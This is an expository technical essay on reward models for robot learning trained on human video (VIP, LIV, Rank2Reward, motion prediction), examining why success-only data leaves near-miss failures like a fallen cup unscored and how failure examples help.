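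$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(o_{\text{first}})\bigr]+\log\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\exp\bigl(1+\gamma\,d(o_{k+1})-d(o_k)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training examples, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of 0.98. (This version follows the derivation and code of Ma and colleagues. The formula in their main text has the signs of the last two distances reversed.)

The first term pulls the start of the stretch towards its goal. The second pushes the earlier of two neighbouring frames away from the goal and draws the later one closer, so distances shrink as the video plays. In the ideal case, each frame's distance is 1 plus 0.98 times the distance of the next frame. Frames one, ten and fifty steps before the goal are then at distances of 1, 9.1 and 31.8. Since these distances come from frame counts, elapsed time can substitute for progress.

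For each stretch, the program also draws three pairs of frames from other videos and pushes them away from the goal. Without labels, it cannot choose these negatives by task. One could show a fallen cup and another a cup placed correctly on a shelf, and the loss would treat both the same way.

Footage of a real accident would be of limited help to VIP. Suppose, in a hypothetical clip, that a cup standing on a shelf takes ten frames to fall over. If the fallen cup is the goal frame, the ideal distance from standing to fallen is only about 9, while the distance from a cup on the counter to one on the shelf fifty frames later is about 32. VIP's distance is also the same in both directions, so the fallen cup would be just as close to the standing one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a symmetric distance assumes actions are as easy to undo as to do, though they did not notice it hurting performance.

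The reward at each step is the reduction in distance to the engineer's goal picture:

$$R_t=d(o_t)-d(o_{t+1})$$

Adding up these rewards over an attempt cancels the intermediate distances and leaves the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. If every attempt starts from the same place, the total depends only on how closely the last camera image resembles the goal picture. Even if the camera filmed the cup falling, the fall changes the total only if it changes the final image.

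VIP's distances do not always fall smoothly on Ego4D. Ma and colleagues explain that a 50-frame snippet may not show a task from beginning to end, so its earlier frames may not be leading towards the last one.

### What VIP's robot tests measured

Ma and colleagues tested VIP on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, running each task three times from each of three camera angles, for a total of 108 runs. The goal picture was the last frame of a successful demonstration. At each step, a planner simulated 32 sequences of movements and used VIP's reward to choose among them. VIP had not been trained on data from the kitchen or the robot, but the planner completed about 30% of the tasks.

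Ma and colleagues then let the planner try more sequences. VIP's success rate rose to about 45%, while R3M and a standard image network often did worse than before. A wider search finds movements with higher scores, so if success falls, the highest scores must be going to movements that do not complete the task. They call this reward hacking. With several of the other networks, the robot's arm ended up further from its correct position, on average, than it started.

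This is probably the strongest result for rewards learned from ordinary human video. VIP's scores stayed reliable under the kind of optimization that exposed flaws in the other networks. The data alone do not explain the difference, because two other methods trained on the same Ego4D clips also did poorly. When the robot learned by trial and error instead of planning, it succeeded in 40% of cases with VIP's reward and in none with a reward given only for finishing the task.

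More than half of the planner's runs still failed, and the success rates do not separate near-misses from attempts that made no progress. Some information about imperfect attempts comes from another comparison, in which Ma and colleagues plotted VIP's rewards against a hand-written reward that used the true positions of the objects and the robot. The two agreed closely from at least one camera angle in 8 of the 12 tasks. The plots also contained places where the two rewards conflicted, though fewer than for R3M. This comparison tested how well the reward tracks progress during an attempt, and a reward can do that well but still score a wrong ending too highly.

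Ma and colleagues used VIP to train a real robot arm from about 20 demonstrations per task. The policy learned to copy the recorded movements, with more weight on those that earned a higher reward. In ten test attempts at each task, it closed a drawer ten times (five with plain copying), pushed a bottle into place nine times (five), put a toy melon on a plate six times (one) and folded a towel nine times (two).

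The drawer task is the closest these experiments came to using a reward to sort good behaviour from bad, because its training data contained 20 failed attempts alongside 10 successful ones. All the demonstrations for the other three tasks were successful. VIP's reward must have favoured many of the useful movements, since weighting by it doubled the success rate on the drawer task. But Ma and colleagues do not describe how the attempts failed. The weights also apply to single movements, so the policy could benefit even if VIP could not tell which attempts had closed the drawer. R3M's reward raised success on the same task from one attempt in ten to eight in ten, but failed completely on the melon and towel tasks.

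### Tying the label to the last frame

VIP requires an image of the finished task. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to language, so users can type an instruction instead. The model starts from CLIP and is trained on about 90,000 clips from EPIC-KITCHENS. As in VIP, a training stretch can begin anywhere in a clip, but it always runs to the clip's last frame, so what the goal looks like depends on where annotators ended the clip.

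In defining its training data, LIV also assumes that each label is text "describing the video outcome" in the last frame. The labels in EPIC-KITCHENS instead name actions, such as "put cup on shelf". LIV treats that label as a statement that the cup is on the shelf, and the last frame as a picture of it there.

The objective adds a second term to VIP's image loss. If $g$ is the last frame of a clip, $l$ is its label and $\cos$ measures how similar their embeddings are, the added term is

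$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(g,l)}}{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{\cos(g_j,l)}}$$

where $g_1,\dots,g_B$ are the last frames of the $B$ clips in a training batch. The loss is small when the label matches its own last frame better than it matches the others. CLIP's training works in much the same way. Ma and colleagues prove that the two terms are related: if the goal in VIP's loss is a sentence and the "video" is just the last frame repeated, the loss reduces to this one plus a constant.

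The negatives for "put cup on shelf" are thus the last frames of whatever other clips are in the batch, such as an open fridge or a carrot under a tap. A model can distinguish these from a cup on a shelf without recognizing whether the cup is upright. The clip boundary also affects training directly, because if many clips of this action end with a hand still around the cup, training will move the sentence towards images of a hand holding a cup.

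In the LIV experiments, Ma and colleagues gave a planner a written instruction, and the planner used LIV's reward to choose movements. The table shows how often the planner succeeded in a simulated kitchen and in MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. "Extra training" means training with LIV's objective on recordings from the same simulator.

| Reward | Kitchen | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 18.2% |
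| LIV, human video only | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| CLIP with extra training | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| LIV with extra training | 20.0% | 55.2% |

With human video alone, LIV's reward hardly worked in the kitchen. Most of the improvement there came from the simulator's own recordings. Comparing the last two rows suggests that EPIC-KITCHENS added roughly 5 points in the kitchen, which is close to the margin of error, and 10 in MetaWorld. The MetaWorld recordings also had an advantage over human video because their random movements were labelled from the simulator's true state, so the labels described what had actually happened.

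LIV can detect some kinds of bad behaviour. In one video of a successful attempt, a robot lifted a hat much higher than necessary before putting it on a bottle, and LIV's measure of distance to the goal rose before falling again. The planning results count finished tasks and do not show how LIV scored attempts that ended almost correctly.

### Ranking frames

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, kept the order of the frames but gave up counting them. Their network assigns each frame a number $u$, and the probability that frame $i$ comes later than frame $j$ is

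$$\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}$$

Training raises this probability for pairs in which frame $i$ comes later. A demonstration in which the person takes twice as long to put the cup away produces the same ranking, so slowness does less harm than it would in VIP.

Yang and colleagues point out that a ranking learned only from good demonstrations can overrate anything the demonstrations do not contain. They illustrate this with a simulated maze, where the ranking gave high values to areas that no demonstrator had visited. To correct for it, they train a second network, $D$, to distinguish frames in the demonstrations from frames that the robot produces as it practises. The reward for a frame $s$ is

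$$\log p(s)+\alpha\bigl[\log D(s)-\log(1-D(s))\bigr]$$

where $p(s)=1/(1+e^{-u(s)})$ comes from the ranking, $D(s)$ is the estimated probability that the frame belongs to a demonstration, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

This means that if the robot keeps knocking the cup over, those frames become negatives, and no demonstration contains anything like them. The robot's successes also become negatives, because the second network sorts frames by who produced them, not by how the attempt ended. Successful frames resemble the demonstrations, however, so the penalty on them should be smaller. The network could still tell the two apart by background or lighting, and Yang and colleagues list sensitivity to backgrounds as a limitation.

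On a real robot arm, Rank2Reward learned six tasks from demonstration videos, each in under two hours of practice. It swept every object off a table, whereas an older method that used only the second kind of network left 60% of them. Rank2Reward also learned to open a drawer, push an object around an obstacle and draw, all of which the older method failed to learn.

Those demonstrations did not come from the large video collections. Yang and colleagues tested Ego4D separately, without a robot. They took 27,000 clips from its section on hands and objects and used the last frame of each as the goal. By their figures, the clips average eight seconds, which matches Ego4D's fixed clip length, so some goal frames probably show the person already doing something else.

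There was no robot to supply negatives, so frames from other clips were used instead, and failed attempts were no longer a regular source of negatives. On four randomly chosen clips, the reward rose when the goal came from the same clip, but did not rise steadily when it came from a different one. This shows the model can match a frame to its own video, but not that it can tell whether the action in the video worked.

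### Predicting motion instead of counting frames

Measuring the distance to the end of a demonstration is still the most common strategy for learning this kind of reward, according to *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026). The paper lists VIP, LIV, and two methods from late 2025, TimeRewarder and VLD.

Verghese and Atkeson object that people in ordinary videos pause, get interrupted and do several things at once. Suppose someone carrying a cup to a shelf stops for five seconds to answer a question. The pause puts every earlier frame five seconds further from the goal in time, although the cup is no further from the shelf. They also share the concern that a model trained mostly on successes may reward attempts that only look right.

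Their alternative, Motion Prediction Reward, learns how objects move. For a task such as opening a microwave, they gather clips with matching labels from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. Software finds the microwave in each clip and tracks points on its surface, and a network learns to predict where those points will be in the next frame. The loss is the squared prediction error, so training uses no negative examples.

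When the robot practises, the same software tracks the points on its own microwave. The reward at each step depends on how closely the points' direction of motion matches the prediction. The robot earns nothing if the points move in the opposite direction, or if its arm moves while the microwave stays still. The method can therefore withhold reward for one important kind of failure without training on an example of it. A toppled cup is harder to handle because, although the reward should drop while the cup tips over, the robot has by then already earned most of the reward for carrying it to the shelf.

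Clip boundaries still matter in this method, though less than before. The network receives the current frame's position as a fraction of the clip, and that fraction changes if an annotator moves the start or end. Verghese and Atkeson remove footage in which the relevant object is not visible, because they found that the start and end times in large collections are not always accurate.

The first version of their reward also had a shortcut. Finishing the task ended the attempt and any further reward, so the robot kept moving the object around instead. Subtracting one from the reward at every step removed the incentive to stall.

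To compare the reward with VIP, they trained a policy on ten demonstrations of each of three tasks and let it practise for 100 attempts, which took an hour to an hour and a half. They repeated this three times for each reward and tested each resulting policy 20 times.

| Task | Before practice | After practice with Motion Prediction Reward | After practice with VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
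| Fold cloth | 45% | 73.3% | 8.3% |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 56.7% | 21.7% |

Practising with VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. Two of the failures resemble the near-miss in the cup example. In one attempt at the microwave task, the gripper missed the handle and the arm pulled back anyway. VIP gave the attempt some positive reward even though the door had not moved, while Motion Prediction Reward gave it none. In one run of the cloth task, the robot stopped picking up the first corner and instead moved its gripper straight to the opposite corner and waited there.

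The goal picture for the cloth showed the gripper above the two stacked corners, and the robot had matched the gripper's position but not the cloth's. This is direct evidence that a reward trained on Ego4D can favour a failed attempt. It does not show that Ego4D's clip boundaries caused the error, since the misleading gripper was in the goal picture. Verghese and Atkeson suggest two other causes, the scarcity of failures in human video and the visual difference between people and robots, but their experiment does not separate them.

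The comparison also favours their method because they trained a separate motion model for each task, while VIP is a single model for all tasks. In simulation, where the robot could practise for 300,000 steps, it learned to open a cabinet about equally well with either reward, though it learned to open a microwave more slowly with VIP. In the real-world microwave task, results with VIP also varied widely from run to run.

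Newer reward models often learn from robot recordings instead. RoboReward, by Lee and colleagues, rates a whole attempt from 1 to 5. On the simulated microwave, Verghese and Atkeson found that the robot learned better with RoboReward than with a success signal alone, but worse than with any of the rewards given at every step, including VIP's. They suggest combining the two kinds, using human video to guide the robot's movements and a model like RoboReward to judge the result. The judgment about a fallen cup would then no longer depend on human video.

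The table lists what each method uses as positives and negatives, and whether a near-miss could be one of the negatives.

| Method | Positive | Negative | Could a near-miss be a negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | Two videos with the same task label | Two videos with different task labels | Only if it has its own label, and none of the 15 tasks is a failed attempt |
| R3M | A later frame with the clip's sentence | Earlier frames and other clips | Yes if it stops short; only by chance if it ends wrongly |
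| VIP | The last frame of a stretch as the goal | Earlier frames and other clips | Yes if it stops short; only by chance if it ends wrongly |
| LIV | The clip's last frame with its label | Earlier frames (image term) and the last frames of other clips (text term) | Yes if it stops short, in the image term; otherwise only by chance |
| Rank2Reward with a robot | Later frames and demonstration frames | Earlier frames and the robot's own frames | Yes, along with the robot's successes |
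| Rank2Reward on Ego4D | Later frames and frames from the goal's clip | Earlier frames and frames from other clips | Yes if it stops short; only by chance if it ends wrongly |
| Motion Prediction Reward | The motion of objects in human clips | None | No |

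## What successful examples cannot settle

Most methods trained on human video use a cup lying on its side as a negative example only by chance. If they never do, training on those clips cannot determine how the finished model will score such a cup. The reason is mathematical, and a two-feature version of the cup example shows what can happen as a result.

### Two rewards with the same loss

Let $R$ be a reward model and $p$ the distribution that supplies its training examples. Training looks for an $R$ with a small average loss

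$$L(R)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\bigl[\ell(R(x),y)\bigr]$$

where $x$ is a frame, $y$ is its label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong score. Now take a second model, $R'$, that agrees with $R$ on every frame that can occur in training but gives near-misses a different score. If near-misses have probability zero under $p$, they add nothing to the average, and $L(R)=L(R')$. One model can score a fallen cup at 0 and the other at 1.

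The same holds for losses that compare frames or whole videos, such as those of VIP and DVD, if all the frames and videos come from the training data. More clips of the same kind cannot distinguish the competing models, and neither can held-out clips, which have the same gap. A penalty on complexity selects the simpler model, regardless of how it scores fallen cups.

The assumption that failures never appear among clips labelled as successes is an idealisation. If one "put cup on shelf" clip in a thousand ends with a fallen cup, the loss slightly favours a model that accepts fallen cups. The labelled failures in Something-Something favour a model that rejects them, as long as training keeps their full labels.

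### A standing cup and a withdrawn hand

We can describe the cup example with two features. S is 1 if the cup stands upright on the shelf. H is 1 if the cup is on the shelf, in any position, and the hand has withdrawn. Reward S is given when S is 1, and reward H is given when H is 1. Suppose for now that the training clips cut from a hand carrying the cup to the cup standing alone on the shelf, so both features change from 0 to 1 at the same time.

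| Scene | S | H | In the training clips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand carrying the cup | 0 | 0 | Yes, as unfinished |
| Cup standing, hand gone | 1 | 1 | Yes, as finished |
| Cup standing, hand still around it | 1 | 0 | No |
| Cup on its side, hand gone | 0 | 1 | No |

Both rewards score every training frame correctly. So do two other rules, one that requires both features and one that accepts either.

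Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts, withdrawing its gripper each time, and leaves the cup standing in 40 and on its side in 60. Reward S classifies all 100 correctly, while reward H labels them all successes and is right on 40. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, because it gets every success right and every failure wrong. An engineer who tested only on the 40 successes would find both rewards 100% accurate.

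Bekker and Davis (2018) describe the general form of this problem in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. If the labelled successes are a random sample of all successes, we can use them to estimate a classifier's recall (the share of real successes it accepts) but not its precision (the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded). Here recall is 100% for both rewards, but precision is 100% for S and 40% for H.

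### Which rule a network learns

When several rules have the same loss, which one training reaches depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure. Changing a network's score for one image usually changes its scores for others, so some rules are easier to reach than others.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used training sets with this kind of tie. In one, simple drawings varied in colour, shape, size and orientation, and each feature predicted the label perfectly. The researchers trained three types of network, ten times each, and tested them on drawings in which the features predicted different labels. All three types relied mainly on colour, two of them so heavily that their accuracy on the other features was at chance.

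To explain the order of preference, Scimeca and colleagues measured how small a network could be and still memorise the labels for each feature. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even their largest network, with 273,000 parameters, could not memorise the labels for orientation.

That result is a little worrying for the cup example, because a standing cup and a fallen one differ mainly in orientation. But it is only an analogy. The drawings were tiny and abstract, and tipping over a real cup also changes its outline, its shadow and the position of its handle. The study did not compare orientation with the absence of a hand.

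When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the set of tied features, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, none of the three labelled features accounted for the networks' perfect scores on the tied data, which suggests that the networks were using a cue that nobody had labelled. An engineer who thinks of S and H may likewise have missed the cue the model uses.

Architecture can also favor the intended rule over a shortcut when the training examples fit both. In the example of stars and moons, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, unlike their plain network, would avoid the position shortcut by design because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image.

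### Which negatives separate the two rewards

A negative example separates reward S from reward H only if the two features differ in it. Both features are 0 in earlier frames of the same clip and in most clips of other tasks, so most of these negatives cannot separate the rewards. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) describes another common approach, which trains a classifier to distinguish successful outcomes from random states. A random state is unlikely to show a case where the features differ, such as a cup that someone has just put on a shelf and knocked over.

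Some negatives from other tasks would help by chance. For example, a clip of someone laying a bottle on its side on a shelf looks much like a clip of a fallen cup, and its label differs from "put cup on shelf". But the training procedure does not search for such clips.

Labelled near-misses break the tie even in small numbers. Take 500 successes, 500 ordinary negatives and 10 fallen cups labelled as failures. A model that uses only H must give the same probability to all 510 frames in which the hand has gone, and the best it can do is 500/510, or about 0.98. Its logarithmic loss over the whole set is then

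$$-500\ln\tfrac{500}{510}-10\ln\tfrac{10}{510}\approx 49$$

A model that uses S can bring this to zero. The difference averages only about 0.05 per example over 1,010 examples, so a network could fail to reduce it until late in training, or memorise the ten images instead. Some experimental evidence suggests that networks do respond to counterexamples. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that a network favoured a low-level cue over a high-level one when both predicted the label. After the researchers added examples in which the low-level cue was wrong, the network used the high-level cue as well.

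### When a clip runs on past completion

Real clips usually include a step that the example has left out so far. After standing the cup on the shelf, the person lets go and draws their hand back. Suppose this takes ten frames and the clip ends when the hand is gone. The task is complete throughout those frames, but a method that uses the last frame as its goal treats the task as unfinished.

If the method labels the last frame as a success and all earlier frames as failures, the loss now penalises reward S for accepting earlier frames where the cup is standing with a hand around it. The rule that accepts either feature also fails, but reward H and the rule that requires both features fit all the labels. The late ending therefore rules out S, the correct reward, and leaves two others, one of which, H, accepts a fallen cup. The loss is the same for both, but H is simpler because it doesn't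 depend on which way up the cup is.

Methods that rank frames need a slightly different calculation. Let the score of a frame be

$$u=a\,S+b\,H$$

and require later frames to score higher. Between the standing cup with a hand around it and the final frame, only H changes, so $b$ has to be positive. Reward S has $b=0$ and scores the two frames equally, which costs it $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ for each such pair in a standard ranking loss. Between the cup in mid-air and the cup standing in the hand, only S changes, so $a$ has to be positive too.

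A ranking over the whole clip thus forces the model to give credit for both features, so reward H alone does not fit the ranking either. A fallen cup with the hand gone scores $b$, and a standing cup with the hand still on it scores $a$. The clips do not determine whether $a$ or $b$ is larger. If $b$ is larger, a robot earns more by knocking the cup over and moving its hand away than by standing the cup up and holding on.

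The effect can be calculated for VIP, which counts frames to the goal. If the goal is the hand-free frame and someone stood the cup on the shelf ten frames earlier, VIP's ideal distance at the moment of placement is about 9, even though the cup doesn't change between the two frames. Liang and colleagues observe something similar about RynnValue, a newer reward model that predicts the seconds left until completion. Its training targets come from time stamps, so they depend on the person's speed, any pauses and the moment chosen as the end.

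Cutting every clip at the moment of completion removes this pressure. The last frame then shows a standing cup with a hand around it, so reward S fits again, and reward H fails because H is never 1. But the clips no longer show any scene without the hand, so the loss does not constrain the score of a cup alone on the shelf, whether standing or fallen. The rule that accepts either feature fits these clips and also accepts a fallen cup with no hand around it.

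The early cut also allows the other near-miss, in which a robot presses the cup against the shelf and never lets go. We cannot tell from the algebra how strongly a real network responds to these pressures.

### What training against the reward does to rare successes

A reward model with a low error rate can still mislead a robot that rarely succeeds. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 attempts and succeeds in 1% of them. The reward model accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures, so its balanced accuracy is 95%. It accepts 95 of the 100 real successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures. The share of accepted attempts that are real is

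$$\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.01\times0.95+0.99\times0.05}=\frac{95}{590}\approx 16\%$$

If the robot succeeded half the time, about 95% of the attempts the same model accepted would be real successes. The share is low early in training because successes are rare then, which is also when the robot depends most on its reward.

An overall false-positive rate of 5% can also hide a much higher rate for one type of failure. Suppose that 495 of the failures are fallen cups and the other 9,405 are cups that never left the counter. A model that accepts every fallen cup and rejects every cup that never left the counter has an overall false-positive rate of exactly 5%.

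If the robot then learns by perfectly copying the attempts that the model accepted, it succeeds in 16% of its new attempts and knocks the cup over in the other 84%. Its success rate has risen sixteenfold, but every failure is now a fallen cup, which the model accepts. The model's false-positive rate has therefore gone from 5% to 100%, even though the model hasn't changed. After another round of copying, the success rate falls to about 15%.

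Practical training is less abrupt than this, because engineers often penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Luo and colleagues use the known solution for that case. If $p_0(c)$ is the initial frequency of an outcome $c$, such as a fallen cup, its frequency after training is

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_0\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_0\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\bigr]}$$

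where $r$ is the reward, $\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over the initial policy's attempts, and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization. If all standing cups score $r_S$ and all fallen ones score $r_F$, the ratio between the two outcomes becomes

$$\frac{p_\beta(\text{standing})}{p_\beta(\text{fallen})}=\frac{p_0(\text{standing})}{p_0(\text{fallen})}\,e^{(r_S-r_F)/\beta}$$

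Reward H scores standing and fallen cups equally, so a robot that starts with five fallen cups for every standing one keeps that ratio however hard it trains, even as both outcomes replace the attempts that left the cup on the counter. If standing cups score slightly higher on average, weak optimization slowly improves the ratio. But if some fallen cups get the highest scores, strong optimization moves the policy toward them, and the success rate eventually falls.

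The simulated drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues followed the milder pattern. The reward model's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for openings of the wrong drawer, and 0.32 for all initial attempts. Training raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. The reward model was trained on failures as well as successes, so the experiment supports the account of optimization but does not test success-only data.

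The harm depends on how the engineer uses the score. Liang and colleagues point out that choosing among finished attempts requires only that the score rank them correctly, whereas training a policy to maximize the score pushes the policy toward the score's errors.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

The argument so far assumes that the reward model never trains on near-misses, but it will if it keeps learning while the robot practises. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) studies rewards learned from examples of a desired outcome, such as images of a finished task. The paper notes that it is unclear how to choose negative examples for a success classifier, and that a robot can learn to exploit the resulting classifier.

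Their method, which adapts adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, takes the negatives from the current policy, as Rank2Reward does with a robot. In the cup example, suppose that all the successful examples show a standing cup and that the policy leaves 40% of its cups standing and 60% fallen. Given equal numbers of examples and attempts, the best classifier assigns each scene the probability

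$$D=\frac{\text{share among examples}}{\text{share among examples}+\text{share among attempts}}$$

This is $1/(1+0.4)\approx0.71$ for a standing cup and 0 for a fallen one. A classifier that used only H would give both 0.5 and have a higher loss, which breaks the tie without anyone having to label a failure. Fallen cups also become common among the negatives as soon as the policy starts producing them, so the contrasts are available when they are needed.

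As in Rank2Reward, even the policy's successes count as negatives. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that this becomes harmful as the policy improves, because once most of its attempts succeed, the classifier can separate them from the demonstrations only by irrelevant details. In their simulated lifting task, an adversarial classifier kept recognising the demonstrations it had trained on, but fewer and fewer held-out ones.

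They propose treating the robot's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If $\eta$ is the proportion of successes in the mixture, the failures that a model wrongly accepts, as a share of all attempts, are

$$\text{share of attempts accepted}-\eta\times\text{share of demonstrations accepted}$$

For the 100 attempts in the cup example, $\eta$ is 0.4. Reward H accepts every attempt and every demonstration, so its result is $1-0.4=0.6$, the share of fallen cups. Reward S accepts 40 attempts, so its result is $0.4-0.4=0$. We can therefore detect the error in reward H without knowing which cups fell.

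It requires a value for $\eta$, and Bekker and Davis explain why this cannot be estimated from the data without further assumptions. If 20% of all examples are labelled as successes, the true success rate could be 20% with every success labelled, or 40% with half of them labelled. Xu and Denil set $\eta$ by hand, as does *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which uses 0.5 throughout.

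A poor choice of $\eta$ can favor a model that rejects everything. If the engineer sets $\eta$ to 0.1 in the cup example, the full loss, which also counts rejected demonstrations, is only 0.1 for that model but 0.3 for reward S. Xu and Denil found the same tendency in the lifting task. Low values produced a classifier that labeled every attempt a failure, high values produced one that labeled every attempt a success, and 0.5 worked best. The right value also rises as the robot improves, though Xu and Denil kept theirs fixed.

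With $\eta$ at 0.5, the classifier recognised all the held-out demonstrations and rejected held-out failures. The robot learned to lift nearly as well as the expert. In a harder stacking task, it did worse than the expert but much better than with the ordinary adversarial method.

These results do not carry over directly to human video. The demonstrations came from the same simulated arm as the attempts, whereas in Ego4D every success shows a human hand and every robot attempt shows a gripper. A model could accept every demonstration and reject every attempt just by checking for a human hand. Its loss would be as low as that of reward S, but it would give the robot no useful reward. Xu and Denil tested a smaller mismatch, in which the other objects on the table had different shapes, and their method still did better than the ordinary one. They acknowledge that their loss encourages the model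 to accept a certain proportion of attempts, but that which ones it accepts depends on the network's built-in tendencies.

### What a model may know already

A reward model that starts from a pretrained network may already encode how cups should stand. The tie in the loss does not rule this out, because it concerns only what can be learned from the clips. If the network starts with a good rule, changing that rule would not lower the loss on the clips.

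Further training may still change which cue a pretrained model relies on. Scimeca and colleagues started networks from weights that already relied on shape, size or orientation, disturbed those weights, and retrained the networks on data where every cue predicted the label equally well. The more they disturbed the weights, the more the networks came to rely on colour. A pretrained model that recognises upright cups could similarly lose some of that ability if further training rewards it for relying on hands, although the study did not test a reward model.

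Recent models judge outcomes fairly well. Liang and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to score several real robot attempts at the same task. It gave its highest score to the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. This is good evidence that earlier training supplies information about success that demonstrations alone may lack. It is weaker evidence about how well models judge near-misses, since the most complete attempt in a group can be easy to spot.

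Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with people's judgments of which of two robot attempts was better, and found that agreement depended on the task. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs when the robot had to pick something up and place it, but on only 52% to 62% when it had to use a tool. Guessing would give 50%. Tian and colleagues suggest that the models put too much weight on signs of progress that merely accompany success in their training data.

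A failed attempt may also look different enough from the successes for a model to reject it without having learned anything about failure. A cup in pieces on the floor looks unlike any of the successful examples, and a reward based on distance to a goal picture will probably give it a low score. This relies on what Bekker and Davis call smoothness, the assumption that similar examples tend to have the same label, so an example far from every known success is probably a failure. The assumption helps least with a cup lying neatly on the shelf, which is close to the successes in most respects.

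A reward model can also score unfamiliar images too high. In one of Xu and Denil's comparisons, a robot was trained to lift an object using an ordinary learned reward model. The robot dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the model still predicted a high reward. The model had been trained on attempts ranging from random movements to expert ones, but that training had not determined how it should score a scene with no gripper.

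## Tests on failed and near-miss attempts

Researchers test whether a reward model scores near-misses as successes by collecting failed attempts, having people or a simulator label them, and comparing the model's scores for them with its scores for successes. Most of these tests use models trained on robot video or general web data. Few results exist for models trained on Ego4D or EPIC-KITCHENS, and the most direct one dates from 2023.

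### Success detection on Ego4D

Du and colleagues treated success as a yes-or-no question about a short clip, such as "Did the person successfully scoop the ice cream?" They trained Flamingo, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and replies in text), to answer it. Ego4D has no success labels, so they counted a clip as a success once it reached the point of no return, where the object starts to change. For failures, they used the part of the same eight-second clip before the PRE frame, when the change has not yet begun.

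The trained model had a balanced accuracy of 99% on its training clips and 62% on clips from new videos. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%. Without this training, Flamingo scored 50%, or 52% with a few worked examples in its prompt.

The failure clips in this test show the beginnings of actions that were later carried out. For "put cup on shelf", a failure clip might show someone reaching for the cup, but it would not show a cup that has toppled. A model could answer nearly every question correctly by checking whether the object has started to change, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model can recognize near-misses.

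Another experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that something other than these makeshift labels caused the 62%. They also trained Flamingo on chores in a simulated house, where people had marked each attempt as successful or not. Its balanced accuracy was 83% on new attempts at familiar tasks but only 59% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with about 88% for people. Even with real outcome labels, the model did no better on unfamiliar tasks than on unfamiliar Ego4D videos.

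Flamingo did much better in a narrow setting where people had labelled the outcomes. Du and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 recordings of a robot arm inserting gears into a basket or removing them. It then scored 76% to 91%, depending on the task, on video from a camera angle absent from its training data. Policies that copied only the attempts it accepted succeeded 55% to 75% of the time.

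These experiments used a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Later benchmarks measure how well newer models judge outcomes, but they test judgments of robots rather than of people in Ego4D videos, so they give no newer figure for the Ego4D test.

### Reward models and human judges

Tian and colleagues worked with recordings from RoboArena, a project in which several institutions run robot policies on tasks that their own evaluators choose. Different policies attempt the same task from similar starting positions, and an evaluator gives each attempt a score from 0 to 100. The three reward models came from different traditions:

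- ReWiND learned from successful robot demonstrations, plus negatives made by altering them.
- Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model that received further training on estimates of task progress.
- GVL asks a general-purpose model, in this case GPT-5, to rate each frame.

None of these models learned mainly from human clips, but ReWiND had much the same kind of supervision because its training data contained no recorded failures. In the earlier figures, agreement with the evaluators was fairly good for picking and placing objects and close to chance for using tools. It was in the low to mid 60s for pouring and reorienting objects.

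In one recording, a robot is instructed to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate, but some of the nuts miss the plate. The rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising during the spill. In another, a robot lifts a lid with two hands and knocks it into a bowl it was instructed to avoid, and all three models give high rewards. As with the fallen cup, the robot makes roughly the right movements in both attempts but gets the wrong result.

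The agreement figures are harder to interpret than these examples. Tian and colleagues ranked attempts by adding up a model's rewards over all the frames. A robot that pours steadily for ten seconds and then spills keeps the reward it earned before the spill, so a model could give the last frame a low reward and still rank the attempt too high. The rising curves avoid this problem, but they come from a few hand-picked videos.

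One could object that the problem is a lack of touch or force measurements, which cameras do not record, rather than a lack of failure examples. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged these behaviours accurately without such measurements. That is a good answer for spilled nuts, which anyone can see, but it is less convincing for a peg that stops a millimetre short of its hole.

### Showing a model examples of failure

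Tian and colleagues then tested whether examples of failure would help. GVL works through a prompt, so they could add examples without retraining the model. They tried three kinds of prompt:

- Written descriptions of common failures, condensed from the evaluators' comments, made little or no difference.
- Descriptions paired with images from real failed attempts improved accuracy by about 8% on simpler tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures tend to be obvious.
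- Adding a reward for every moment of the failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use, which the images alone had not helped.

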